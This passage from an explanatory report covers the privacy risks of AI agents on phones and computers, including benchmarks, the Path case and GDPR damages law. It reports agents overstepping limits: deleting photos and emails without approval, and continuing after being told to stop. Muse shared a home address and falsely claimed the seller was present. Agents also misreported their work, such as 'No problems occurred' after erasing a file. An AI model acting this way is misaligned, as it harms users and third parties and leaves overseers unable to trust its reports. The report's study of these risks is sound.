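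The profile scores call for some caution because each run displays only about 7 to 10 of a person's 25 attributes, but Cen and colleagues describe the score as a share of all 25. Taken literally, a score of 70% would mean about 17 correct answers, including several about attributes that were not displayed. This is possible because a language model completed the invented profiles so that, for example, income matched occupation. Another language model could guess the missing values in the same way, though real people's attributes are less consistent.

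Cen and colleagues also report that profiles become more complete with repeated exposure. Over five rounds, Qwen2.5VL-7B rose from 34% to 52%, and GPT-5-mini gained 8 percentage points. But each round used the same screenshots, and the model could see its earlier answers, so the test measures what a model gains from several attempts at the same evidence. A separate test, closer to real use, followed 50 invented people through four tasks each, with about three habits or preferences changing between tasks. GPT-5-mini got 68% of the changed attributes right.

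Other checks suggest the basic finding doesn't depend on the artificial setup. GPT-5-mini did about as well on unmodified screenshots with naturally occurring details, and only slightly worse on iPhone screens. Real exposure could be higher, because the researchers removed failed taps and unexpected pop-ups, which would have shown the model more screens.

People who look at the same screenshots as the models don't always notice the risk. In a study with 16 participants, Cen and colleagues asked how exposed they thought each kind of information was. In 32% of the cases that participants rated as low-risk or uncertain, the models had inferred the attribute correctly. Interests and occupation were common examples. A user who checks the screen before starting an agent may therefore underestimate what it reveals.

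### The people in the contacts and messages

All 25 attributes in PriMobiBench describe the phone's owner. The benchmark doesn't measure what a model could learn about people the owner knows, although their data is on many of the same screens. Shen and colleagues planted some details of other people, including names in chat lists and previews of text messages, but they don't report a separate result for those details.

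Besides a phone number, a contact entry may include a home address, a birthday and whatever the user wrote in the notes, such as a door code or the name of a new partner. A label such as "Sam (AA meeting)" reveals something Sam may have told very few people. Even an entry with only a name and number shows that two people know each other.

Messages reveal more than contacts because people who don't use the agent wrote much of the text, and wrote it for a particular reader. A tenant's chat with a landlord, for example, probably contains the landlord's bank details and may contain remarks about a flatmate. In a group chat, one member's agent can read what everyone else writes. If someone who doesn't use the agent deletes a message, they have no control over any copy the agent has already made.

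The same person also appears on many phones. One user might have a plumber's work number, another their home address and a third their date of birth. A company that serves all three users could combine the entries and know more about the plumber than any one of those users does. The studies above test one user's data at a time, so they can't show whether any agent provider does this.

Path, a social network for sharing photos and notes with up to 150 friends, set a precedent long before AI agents. In February 2012 a developer in Singapore was watching the traffic between Path's iPhone app and its servers for an unrelated project. He found that the app had sent the company all the names, email addresses and phone numbers in his address book (Arun, 2012, *Path uploads your entire iPhone address book to its servers*). He didn't remember giving permission, so he created a new account, and the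 same thing happened.

Path's chief executive, Dave Morin, replied that the company used the data to help people find friends and to tell them when friends joined, and for "nothing more". Telling users when friends join requires keeping the details of people who haven't joined. According to the digital rights group EFF, Morin also called the practice an industry standard. Within a day, researchers found similar behaviour in other apps, including the photo-sharing service Hipster. Path apologised and released a version that asked users first.

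The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later charged that Path had collected address books even from users who had not chosen to find friends through their contacts. The app collected them when a user first opened it and again each time the user signed back in. For each contact, it took any available names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, Facebook and Twitter usernames, and dates of birth. To find friends who were already on Path, the company needed at most a way to match those people, and it did not need data about anyone else in the address book.

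Path settled in 2013 without admitting that it had broken the law. It agreed to independent privacy assessments every other year for 20 years. It also paid $800,000 to settle the charge that it had collected children's data without their parents' consent. The separate charge about address books was that Path had deceived its users. The people listed in those address books appear in the case mainly as part of someone else's data. For example, the Justice Department counted more than 3,000 instances in which Path took details of a child's contacts from the child's device.

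Apple responded with a permission prompt. From iOS 6, an app needed the user's explicit permission to read contacts, calendars, photos and reminders, as MacRumors' *Path Reaches Settlement with FTC Over Address Book Privacy Concerns* (2013) recounts. Users could now refuse, but the people in their address books still had no say. An AI agent that asks for contacts today relies on the same kind of prompt.

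An outsider discovered Path's upload because it left from a phone whose traffic he could inspect. Inspecting the phone's traffic would not reveal a cloud agent reading a mailbox through a connector, because that data need not pass through the phone.

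## What happens when an agent copies data out or changes records

When a cloud agent reads the landlord chat, its provider receives a copy. Saving the chat to a file creates another copy, and the messaging app's protections cover neither. Agents also pass data to other people when they fill in forms and send messages, and they can damage data by changing or deleting records.

### The landlord chat as a file

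WhatsApp can export a conversation as a text file with the date, time and sender of each message, and can include the photos. An agent could use that function, copy the text off the screen or, on a Mac with Full Disk Access, read some apps' databases directly. Each method produces an ordinary document without most of the chat's protections.

| Protection | In the messaging app | In the exported file |
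|---|---|---|
| Lock | A fingerprint or passcode can guard the app or a single chat | Anyone using the unlocked phone or computer can open it |
| End-to-end encryption | Only the devices in the conversation can read a message in transit | It is plain text, which an email or storage company can usually read |
| Disappearing messages | The app deletes each message on both sides when a timer runs out | The text stays until someone deletes the file |
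| Deletion by the sender | The landlord can remove a recent message from both phones | The removed message is still there |
| Limits on other apps | The operating system keeps other apps out of the chat's storage | Any program with access to the folder can read it |

A determined recipient could always get around these protections by taking a screenshot, but an agent makes it easier to copy too much without noticing. People who export a chat by hand choose the chat and see the file appear. If a user asks an agent for "everything about the deposit", the export may also include the flatmates' group chat. There may also be several copies, for example on the agent's virtual machine, on the user's laptop and in a backup, and a user who deletes the file after the dispute may delete only one.

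The lock mainly protects the user, but disappearing messages and deletion also protect whoever wrote the message. A flatmate who complained about money in a group chat with a one-week timer could reasonably expect the complaint to be gone a week later. In a deposit dispute, however, the tenant requests an export to get a lasting copy. A landlord who promised in writing to fix the boiler shouldn't be able to destroy the evidence by deleting the message. Exporting the conversation with the landlord and leaving out the group chat would respect both interests fairly well. Exporting only the messages that mention the deposit would expose less about other people, but the landlord could then complain that the tenant had removed the context.

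Since April 2025, people in a WhatsApp chat have been able to turn on Advanced Chat Privacy, which stops everyone in the chat from exporting it. This gives the landlord or flatmate some control over whether the chat is copied, but it blocks only WhatsApp's own export function. An agent can still copy the messages from the screen.

### A reminder about a Signal message

A message can also leave an encrypted app through a notification. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts by Meta employees about unexpected messages from Muse. Muse reminded one employee, on her own phone, to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app. She wrote that she had definitely not given Muse access to other apps and did not recall being asked.

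Notifications are the likely explanation. Any Android app with notification access can read what Signal shows in a new-message notification. A colleague replied that he had found this access switched on by default for Muse. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that Meta's spokesperson said Android users must opt in to this access and that the option is not specific to Muse. The spokesperson also said that employees use different versions of Muse from the public. The colleague and the spokesperson could both be right if the access was on by default only in a staff version, but neither Meta nor the employees have confirmed that.

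Signal users can hide the sender's name and the message text in notifications, but only the recipient controls that setting. The encryption protected the message only until it arrived, and the employee's sister could not control which software read it after that.

Some of the other messages seem not to have contained real data. During a chat about fishing and tides, Muse gave one employee balances for a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. A member of Meta's AI staff blamed hallucinations caused by built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions, and Ma reports that the out-of-context messages were hallucinations. If so, nobody's bank details leaked. But a user who receives such a message can't tell whether the balance is invented or belongs to a stranger.

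### Filling in forms

Most disclosures are more routine. An agent that books a doctor's appointment has to type personal data into a form, and forms often include fields for data the booking doesn't require. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, April 2026) introduced MyPhoneBench, a benchmark that measures how much of this unnecessary data agents provide.

Ordinary apps don't show researchers what an agent typed and then deleted. Tang and colleagues therefore built ten mock Android apps, modelled on services such as food delivery, car insurance and driver licensing, that record every edit to a form even if the agent never submits it. Their benchmark has 250 stand-alone tasks, plus 50 pairs that test whether an agent can use a preference it saved in an earlier session.

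The agent may freely use some of the user's data, such as a name or food preference. For more sensitive items, such as a phone or ID number, it must first ask a simulated user, who always says yes. Since nobody ever refuses, any restraint has to come from the agent. There are three kinds of violation:

- **Unnecessary requests.** The agent asks permission to use data the task doesn't need, such as an insurance ID that the form marks as optional.
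- **Unnecessary repetition.** The agent enters contact details again in a box that has nothing to do with the task, such as a "Priority Scheduling" section that asks for the phone number a second time.
- **Optional fields.** The agent fills in personal details that the form doesn't require. For example, an optional date of birth might sit between two required fields.

An agent's privacy score for a task, from 0 to 1, is its average score on the ones of these checks that it reached. Tang and colleagues counted how often an agent both completed the task and scored at least 0.7. An agent that scores 0 on one check and 1 on the other two gets 0.67, just below 0.7.

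| Model | Tasks completed | Average privacy score | Completed with a score of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 68.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.0% | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.2% | 77.3% | 45.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 57.2% | 71.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.4% | 60.5% | 22.0% |

The share of completed tasks that met the privacy threshold (the last column divided by the first) was 69% for Kimi, 57% for Claude and 44% for Gemini.

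Tang and colleagues attribute Claude's low privacy score partly to its competence. Claude gets further through the forms, so it reaches more fields it could leave empty, whereas an agent that fails early can appear to protect privacy better. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini completed the fewest tasks and also had the lowest privacy score.

All five models did worst at leaving optional fields blank. In the driver licensing app, which has many identity questions, the average score on this check was 41%. Permission prompts can't prevent this, because the agent already has the user's date of birth and is allowed to use it. Tang and colleagues think the cause is a bias towards completing things rather than confusion about access. People often skip optional boxes because typing is a nuisance, but filling in another box takes an agent almost no effort.

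The benchmark covers mostly bookings and similar forms, and the researchers deliberately added the optional fields and repeated questions, so the scores don't show how often agents overshare in real apps. Tang and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold for practical reasons, and other thresholds change the models' ranking. The benchmark also counts text that an agent typed and then deleted, which in a real app might never reach the company behind the form.

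It does not test what agents disclose in messages, broader leaks between apps, or data sent over the network. The tasks centre on the user's own profile, so they provide little evidence of how freely an agent would give out a sister's phone number when a form asks for an emergency contact. Newer models have replaced at least the Claude and Gemini versions it tested.

### The keyboard sale

When Matt Robb was selling a keyboard, Muse gave a buyer Robb's home address under an "always allow" permission. MyPhoneBench does not cover this kind of disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of what followed.

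A buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available and immediately got a yes. He agreed a price with Muse, which sent him the address. Several hours later he arrived at the building in Toronto with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. Muse answered "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and Usman left after 20 minutes. An hour later he received an apology from Robb's account for having "got tied up". Usman thought throughout that he was writing to Robb, who didn't know the conversation had taken place. Robb first wrote to him himself a day later.

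In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, Sataua (2026) says the case raises the question of how much access agents should have, but access was only part of the problem. A buyer collecting a keyboard eventually needs the address, so a rule limiting Muse to data the sale required would have allowed it to use the address. But a careful seller gives it out only after agreeing a time when someone will be at home. Muse sent it without arranging a time, to a person Robb had never heard of, and then falsely told the buyer that Robb was there.

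Robb told the Guardian that he had never given Muse permission to share his pickup address with buyers, but "always allow" covered sharing it. A single switch can't limit sharing to buyers Robb had approved, though Meta could reasonably reply that a pickup address is meant to be given to buyers.

Narrower permissions wouldn't have prevented Muse's other mistake, which was suggesting to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum price he had set for a second item. Meta acknowledged that error when Grantham-Philips asked about it. Nobody was harmed, and Robb and Usman made amends, but Robb pointed out that it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

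Hostile text in the material an agent reads can also lead it to disclose data. Some of the public reports collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) show this.

### Changes nobody asked for

Changing a record can erase the original data, whereas disclosing it leaves the original intact. Suppose the user's address book lists a sister and a former colleague who are both called Anna. The user tells the agent that Anna's house number should be 41, meaning the sister's. If the agent edits the colleague's entry instead, both addresses will be wrong, and the colleague's old house number may not be recorded anywhere else.

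Merging contacts can cause a different problem, in which a mistaken change leads to a disclosure. An agent asked to tidy the address book might combine the two Annas into one entry with two phone numbers. The next message meant for the sister could then go to the colleague.

The benchmark SABench, which *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces, measures how often agents make changes the user didn't authorise. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and none of the requests is malicious. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorised. If W is the set of changes the agent made and A the set it was allowed to make, including minor bookkeeping, then the unauthorised changes are

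W \ A

This measure has the same form as the measure of excess reading, but it counts changes instead of items read. A program compares the two sets, so no language model has to judge the result.

Eleven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agent made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs counted as successful, it was 12.8%.

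That last number includes 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she has sent two with that subject. The agent should ask which one. These tasks have no other goal, so the benchmark counts every run as successful, even if the agent guesses. In the remaining 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. This is a better estimate of how often an agent completes a clear request but also does something it shouldn't.

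Agents did much worse on the ambiguous tasks. They made a change without asking in 38.8% of those runs, although they were instructed to ask when a request was unclear. The rate was 10.6% when the item stood more or less alone, but 76.1% when it belonged to a linked group such as an email thread or a series of meetings. Choosing between the two Annas is a similar problem, though SABench has no address-book tasks.

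People can disagree about what a user has authorised. Three outside reviewers checked a sample of changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the 78 where they reached a clear majority. They thought the agent needed to ask in only 10 of 13 tasks that the benchmark treats as ambiguous. Under a looser rule that counts only changes visible to outsiders, such as an email to a customer, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

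In a further test of three models, telling agents to confirm changes with the user first reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the share of tasks they completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. The extra question is probably worth asking before an agent changes a sister's address, since the user can answer it in a few seconds and a wrong entry may go unnoticed for months.

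### Deletions and syncing

In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records his account that it instead deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that more than 15,000 photos were deleted, including wedding pictures. Futurism describes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that it had made a mistake and that a script had deleted what it took to be a separate, empty folder.

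The agent deleted the files with a terminal command, so they never went to the Trash. According to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, iCloud had already synced the deletion and there was no Time Machine backup. Syncing makes every device match the latest version, even if that version is wrong. A wrong house number for the sister would spread the same way from the user's phone to a laptop and tablet, and to other people's devices if the family shares an address book.

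The photos survived because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Users can recover them during that time, even if they deleted them on another device, unless they have permanently removed them (Apple, *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*). Apple's support staff directed Davidov to this feature. If the couple had noticed the loss two months later, they probably couldn't have recovered the photos. Individual contacts are harder to repair. Both iCloud and Google can restore an address book to an earlier state, but this also reverses every correct change made since.

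In another case from the same month, an agent lost an instruction meant to prevent deletions. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to get her approval before acting. It began deleting messages without approval and continued after she told it to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also describes a large deletion, so the agent probably did remove some.

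Yue explained that her inbox was too large. A model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session exceeds the limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier part. The instruction to seek approval was lost during compression. An instruction in the model's context is only text, and the model may lose it or fail to follow it. If Yue's email service had given the agent permission to read messages but not delete them, compression would not have removed that restriction.

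Zhong and colleagues found 28 cases of lost instructions among 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most of the reports concern coding agents, which work directly on the user's computer. In 207 of the 290 reports, someone had suffered harm or demonstrated a working attack. Of these, 44% involved overwriting, 39% deletion, and the rest leaked secrets. Where the report gave the outcome, at least some data was unrecoverable in 40% of cases.

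In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. An agent's summary of its work is therefore weak evidence that the work went well. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but the share is almost certainly lower in everyday use, because people can only report damage they have found. An empty folder is much easier to spot than a changed digit in an address. The collection also can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went smoothly.

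Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it by giving agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before while interrupting the user less. The approach suits files better than messages, because a file system can't recall a sent email.

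### The sister's address and the accuracy principle

Some accidental changes and losses are personal data breaches under the GDPR, but the accuracy principle in Article 5 applies whether or not there has been a breach. The controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking account of what the data is for.

The user's request to correct the sister's house number helps make the data accurate, but a correction on the phone may not reach every copy. Suppose the agent ordered her a birthday present last month and stored her old address in its memory. Even after the user corrects the contact, next year's present could still go to the wrong house. The household exemption will usually relieve the user of any legal duty here, but a company that is the controller of the stored copy must deal with the old address there too.

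The law requires reasonable steps, so one wrong digit doesn't prove a violation. But SABench shows that agents often guess when two records match a request. A company that knows this would struggle to defend an agent that edits contacts without asking which Anna the user means. Two simple precautions would be to show the user the old and new addresses before saving, and to keep the old one briefly in case of a mistake.

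Accuracy also depends on the purpose of the record. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong answers in a candidate's written exam don't make the data inaccurate, because the script is meant to record what the candidate knew at the time. The same reasoning applies to the landlord chat. If the landlord falsely wrote that the flatmate never paid, a copy of the message is an accurate record of what the landlord wrote, and an agent that corrected the sentence would make the record inaccurate. But if the agent saves "the flatmate doesn't pay rent" in its memory as a fact, the flatmate has good grounds to challenge that entry.

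False information about a person can still be personal data. If Muse invents a bank balance and attributes it to a named employee, the balance is inaccurate personal data about him, even though he never gave Muse any bank details.

Under the right to rectification in Article 16, the sister can require a controller to correct inaccurate data about her without undue delay. The controller normally has a month to respond and can take up to two more if the request is complex. While the controller checks a disputed address, she can ask it to restrict its use of the data. Article 19 also requires the controller to pass any correction on to anyone it has disclosed the address to, such as the shop that sent the present, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

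To use these rights, the sister first has to find out that the company has her address. OpenAI lets users ask it to correct personal information, although Grantham-Philips notes that their rights vary by place. A non-user who wants a correction must also show that an entry reading "Anna" in somebody else's address book is about her. If a company can show that it can't identify her in its data, then under Article 11 it generally doesn't have to correct the entry unless she provides enough information to identify her.

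Better security could make the sister's address harder to correct. In the version Meta has promised, only the user would hold the key to the agent's virtual machine, so Meta could not find or correct her address there. Her quickest remedy is to ask the user, but the GDPR gives her no right to insist as long as the household exemption applies.

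## When exposure counts as a privacy harm

Suppose the sister learns that an agent's provider has held her old address for a year. Whether she can do anything about it depends on what exactly happened, because people use "privacy breach" for at least four different things:

- Exposure: someone or something gains access to personal data, as the agent did to the Plummers' details in the plumber task.
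- Infringement: someone with duties under the GDPR breaks one of its rules, for example by keeping data longer than the purpose requires.
- Personal data breach: under Article 4(12), a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access.
- Damage: the loss or suffering for which a person can claim compensation. It can be material, such as lost money, or non-material, such as distress.

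Each can occur without the others. The examples below assume that the provider is the controller of the data it holds.

| What happens | New exposure | Infringement | Personal data breach | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the Plummers' entries | Yes | Only if the provider had no legal ground or took more than it needed | No | Unlikely |
| The provider keeps the landlord chat for years after the dispute | No | Yes | No | Only if the landlord or flatmate can prove some |
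| A hacker copies the chat despite good security | Yes | Perhaps none | Yes | Possible, but the provider owes nothing without an infringement |
| A software fault overwrites the sister's address on the provider's server | No | Perhaps | Yes | Only if something follows from it, such as a lost parcel |

In a case about Bulgaria's revenue agency, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that a successful attack, as in the hacker example, does not prove that the security was bad. According to the court's press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), courts must examine the actual security measures, though the controller has to prove that they were appropriate.

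Altering or losing personal data can be a breach, although most publicised breaches are leaks. If an agent edits the wrong contact in a company's address book, the company has probably had a personal data breach. The company would struggle to argue that no security was broken because the agent used its permissions as granted, since Article 32 lists accidental alteration among the risks that security measures must address. Two duties apply even without proof of damage. The controller must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

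### Contextual integrity

These definitions don't explain why an exposure is wrong. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Cornell Tech, proposed an answer in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her account, people share information in settings such as a clinic, a tenancy or a family, and each setting has norms about where the information may go. A flow of information respects privacy if it follows those norms and is presumed to be a violation otherwise.

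Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared (for example, in confidence or because the law requires it). Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. A doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Norms can be out of date, so a new practice that breaks them may be justified if it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did.

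The plumber gave out a work number so that customers could call it, and an agent that looks it up for a customer uses it as the plumber intended. The Plummers' case is harder because their details now also reach a company. If the company handles the details only to return a search result, its role resembles that of a phone's own search function, and few people would object. If it keeps them to build profiles, it becomes a new recipient that uses them for its own purposes.

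Landlords and tenants generally know that written messages can become evidence, so sending the landlord chat to whoever decides the deposit dispute fits the norms. Including the flatmate's complaint about money from a group chat in the same file doesn't, because he was writing to the people he lived with. The sister gave her address so that her family could write to her, which is a reason to correct it but not to give it to a shop's marketing department.

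### Kinds of injury

Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, two American law professors, start from the injury instead. They wrote *Privacy Harms* (2022) partly because American courts often dismiss privacy cases when the plaintiff can't point to a familiar kind of loss. They sort the injuries into seven types:

- physical, as when a violent ex-partner obtains an address
- economic, such as fraud
- reputational
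- psychological, meaning distress or disturbance
- autonomy, which includes manipulation, loss of control over one's data, thwarted expectations, and chilling effects (people holding back from saying or doing lawful things)
- discrimination
- relationship, meaning damage to the trust between people

In the plumber task, the plumber suffers none of these harms and may gain a customer. In the landlord task, the flatmate could suffer economic and relationship harm if the landlord learns about the money trouble. In the sister task, a mistake might only mean a lost birthday present, but the harm could be physical if the wrong house belongs to someone she has moved away from.

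The two theories often agree, but not always. If the landlord loses the deposit dispute because of an honest export of the chat, he suffers an economic injury and perhaps a reputational one, even though the flow of information followed the norms. If the agent edits the wrong Anna's data, there may be an injury even though no information has gone anywhere new, so contextual integrity is of little help in explaining it.

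The remaining case is a message that an agent reads and no human ever sees. One example is the flatmate's message about asthma, which turned up in the search for "boiler". The agent continues its task, and the provider deletes the text an hour later. Nobody has defrauded or embarrassed the flatmate, who may never find out. For Nissenbaum, health information that the flatmate gave to a friend has gone to a company, and that transfer needs justifying whether or not it has consequences. Citron and Solove's list covers the case only as an autonomy harm, through loss of control or a thwarted expectation.

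A sceptic could say that calling this an autonomy injury merely renames the violation. Citron and Solove partly answer this objection by arguing that whether a lawsuit requires an injury should depend on its purpose. A claim for compensation needs an injury to compensate, but a case meant to deter a company from breaking the rules doesn't. Similarly, under the GDPR, regulators can fine a controller or order it to stop without showing that anyone suffered, while a person seeking compensation has to prove damage.

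### What the EU's court counts as damage

Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers material or non-material damage as a result of an infringement. The leading case concerned a kind of inference that an agent's model could also make. Österreichische Post, an Austrian company that traded in addresses, used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data. It inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a certain party. The company never passed the inference on, but the man was offended when he learned of it and claimed €1,000 for great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure.

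*Österreichische Post* (CJEU, 2023) held that a claim for compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR requires an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them. An infringement alone is not enough, since Article 82 would then have no reason to mention damage separately. But the court also rejected the Austrian rule that the damage must be serious. According to its press release, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), such a threshold would vary from one court to the next. The claimant had already won an order requiring the company to stop processing his data, for which he didn't have to meet the Austrian threshold.

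In the Bulgarian case, decided in December 2023, attackers had published data about millions of people online, and many sued the revenue agency because they feared misuse. The CJEU held that such fear can in itself be non-material damage, but the national court must check that it is well founded. A month later, the CJEU's *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (2024) dealt with an employee who had handed a customer's documents to the wrong person. The court held that the customer's fear is not non-material damage if that person never became aware of the data, because the risk of misuse is then purely hypothetical.

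However, exposure can count as harm even if nobody misuses the data. The law firm Bristows describes a ruling that victims of data theft can claim compensation even if no thief has used their identity. Heise's *Job application data breach* reports a ruling against a bank that had revealed a job applicant's failed salary negotiations to an outsider. The judges accepted that worry and anger can count as damage if the applicant proves having felt them. They added that the controller's degree of fault doesn't affect the amount of compensation. An agent provider therefore couldn't pay less on the grounds that its software exposed the data by accident.

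Loss of control is the most disputed kind of damage. The GDPR's preamble lists it among the harms that a breach may cause, alongside identity theft and discrimination. Courts and lawyers have argued over whether it is damage in itself or only a cause of damage, such as fear. A flatmate who discovers that a provider holds the chat, but who isn't particularly upset, could claim only if loss of control is itself damage.

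Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the view in November 2025 that loss of control is itself damage. According to *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026), the judges compared the language versions of the CJEU's rulings, some of which use "cause" and others "constitute". They pointed out that if loss of control only causes damage, it is hard to identify what that damage would be, since the CJEU doesn't require further tangible consequences. Their view didn't decide the case, because criminals had already offered the claimant's data for sale.

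The CJEU returned to the subject on 19 March 2026 in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC*. A man in Austria had subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and, 13 days later, asked for a copy of his data. The optician refused, calling him a serial claimant who made such requests to provoke refusals and then demand money. The court held that non-material damage includes loss of control over one's data and uncertainty about whether a company has processed it. However, the claimant must prove actual damage, distinct from the infringement itself, and must not have been the determining cause of that damage.

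Allnutt and Becker read this as support for the German court. The wording leaves some doubt, because a flatmate with no feelings about the copy might struggle to show damage distinct from the infringement. In a case against Meta, a court in Erfurt had asked the CJEU directly whether a brief loss of control is damage, but that reference had been withdrawn by February 2026.

*Brillen Rottler* also matters to non-users because the judges held that a person can claim compensation for a refusal to answer an access request, even if the damage doesn't come from processing as such. The sister can therefore ask an agent's provider whether it holds data about her, and if it wrongly refuses to answer and leaves her worrying, she may be entitled to compensation. The provider would find it hard to use the optician's defence against her, because she never gave it her address.

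Some exposures still don't count as harm. Freshfields, another law firm, describes a man who received three advertising letters by post after a database company failed to record his objection. The German court rejected his claim because he had not lost control of data that was already public and had no reason to fear that the printer or the postal service would misuse it. A provider that sends a plumber's advertised number to an outside company's model could make a similar argument. That argument would be less convincing for the note about an AA meeting in Sam's contact entry.

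Damages for successful claims can also be small. In an earlier case about data scraped from Facebook, the German federal court suggested about €100 for loss of control alone. The EU's General Court awarded €50,000 for an unlawful disclosure by the EU's anti-fraud office, under a separate regulation that covers EU institutions, but the claimant had proved medical effects and the loss of a professorship (JD Supra, *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*).

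Small sums of compensation add up when many people are affected. After hackers stole the data of 1.2 million people from Latvia's road traffic authority, the CJEU judge Ineta Ziemele said in a television interview that all of them could claim for moral harm without waiting for the data to be misused, according to Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026). Her remarks are not a ruling, and they go further than the case law, which requires each person to prove damage.

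### England: letters that nobody may have opened

English judges have had to decide whether data can cause damage if nobody reads it. In August 2019 Paymaster, which administered the Sussex Police pension scheme, posted more than 750 benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. Each contained an officer's date of birth, national insurance number and salary. The High Court let claims proceed only where there was evidence that someone had opened the envelope, which left 14. The judge called the rest a "near miss" and thought there had been no real processing if nobody had read the statement.

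In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal overturned this. It held that storing the addresses and producing the statements already counted as processing, so the officers did not have to prove that anyone had read the statements. The court also declined to adopt a threshold of seriousness. It wasn't bound by the CJEU's rulings since Brexit, but saw no good reason to interpret the same words differently.

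The officers must still show that their fears were reasonable given what they knew at the time. Each needs a specific reason to think that someone would open the envelope and that misuse would follow. Many will probably fail. Only 37 people accepted the offer of free fraud protection, and nearly six years later no misuse had come to light. One officer has a more specific fear because his old address belonged to the parents of a former partner with whom he had serious disputes about money.

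If the same test applied to agents, a flatmate whose messages are on a provider's server would need a reason to expect that someone would read and misuse them. Evidence that staff had looked at users' chats might be enough, but the copy alone would not. English law also appears less open than EU law to claims for loss of control alone. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected such claims under the Data Protection Act 1998, which preceded the GDPR, and the officers in *Farley* dropped their claim for loss of control.

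Paymaster appealed to the UK Supreme Court on the threshold of seriousness. The court's case page, *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited*, gives the hearing dates as 7 and 8 October 2026 and lists no judgment. *Businesses could face flood of 'trivial' compensation claims over GDPR worries* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that businesses fear a "raft" of "trivial" claims if the officers win. The requirement of a well-founded fear already excludes many such claims, though a company has to pay lawyers to argue that a fear is not well founded.

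### The United States: a false alert in a file

The US Supreme Court reached a very different result in *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), on facts close to those of *Österreichische Post*. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and added an alert to a customer's file if the names matched. The class action covered 8,185 people with these alerts. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses during the period at issue.

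The court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 could sue for damages over the alerts. It found that the other 6,332 had not suffered a "concrete harm", which anyone suing in a federal court must show. The majority compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. It also doubted that showing the information to TransUnion's own employees, or to the company that printed its letters, would count as publication. The dissenting justices thought that being wrongly labelled a possible terrorist was enough harm to sue over.

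An agent might wrongly infer that the flatmate is unemployed and store this in its memory. If the provider infringes the GDPR by keeping the inference, and the flatmate finds out and is upset, the flatmate could have a claim in the EU even though nobody else has seen it. In an American federal court, the stored inference would resemble the letter in the drawer. The comparison isn't exact, because the majority also listed intrusion on private affairs among the traditionally recognised harms, and intrusion doesn't require publication. A plaintiff could argue that the agent intruded by reading the messages.

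### Does it matter if only a machine reads a message?

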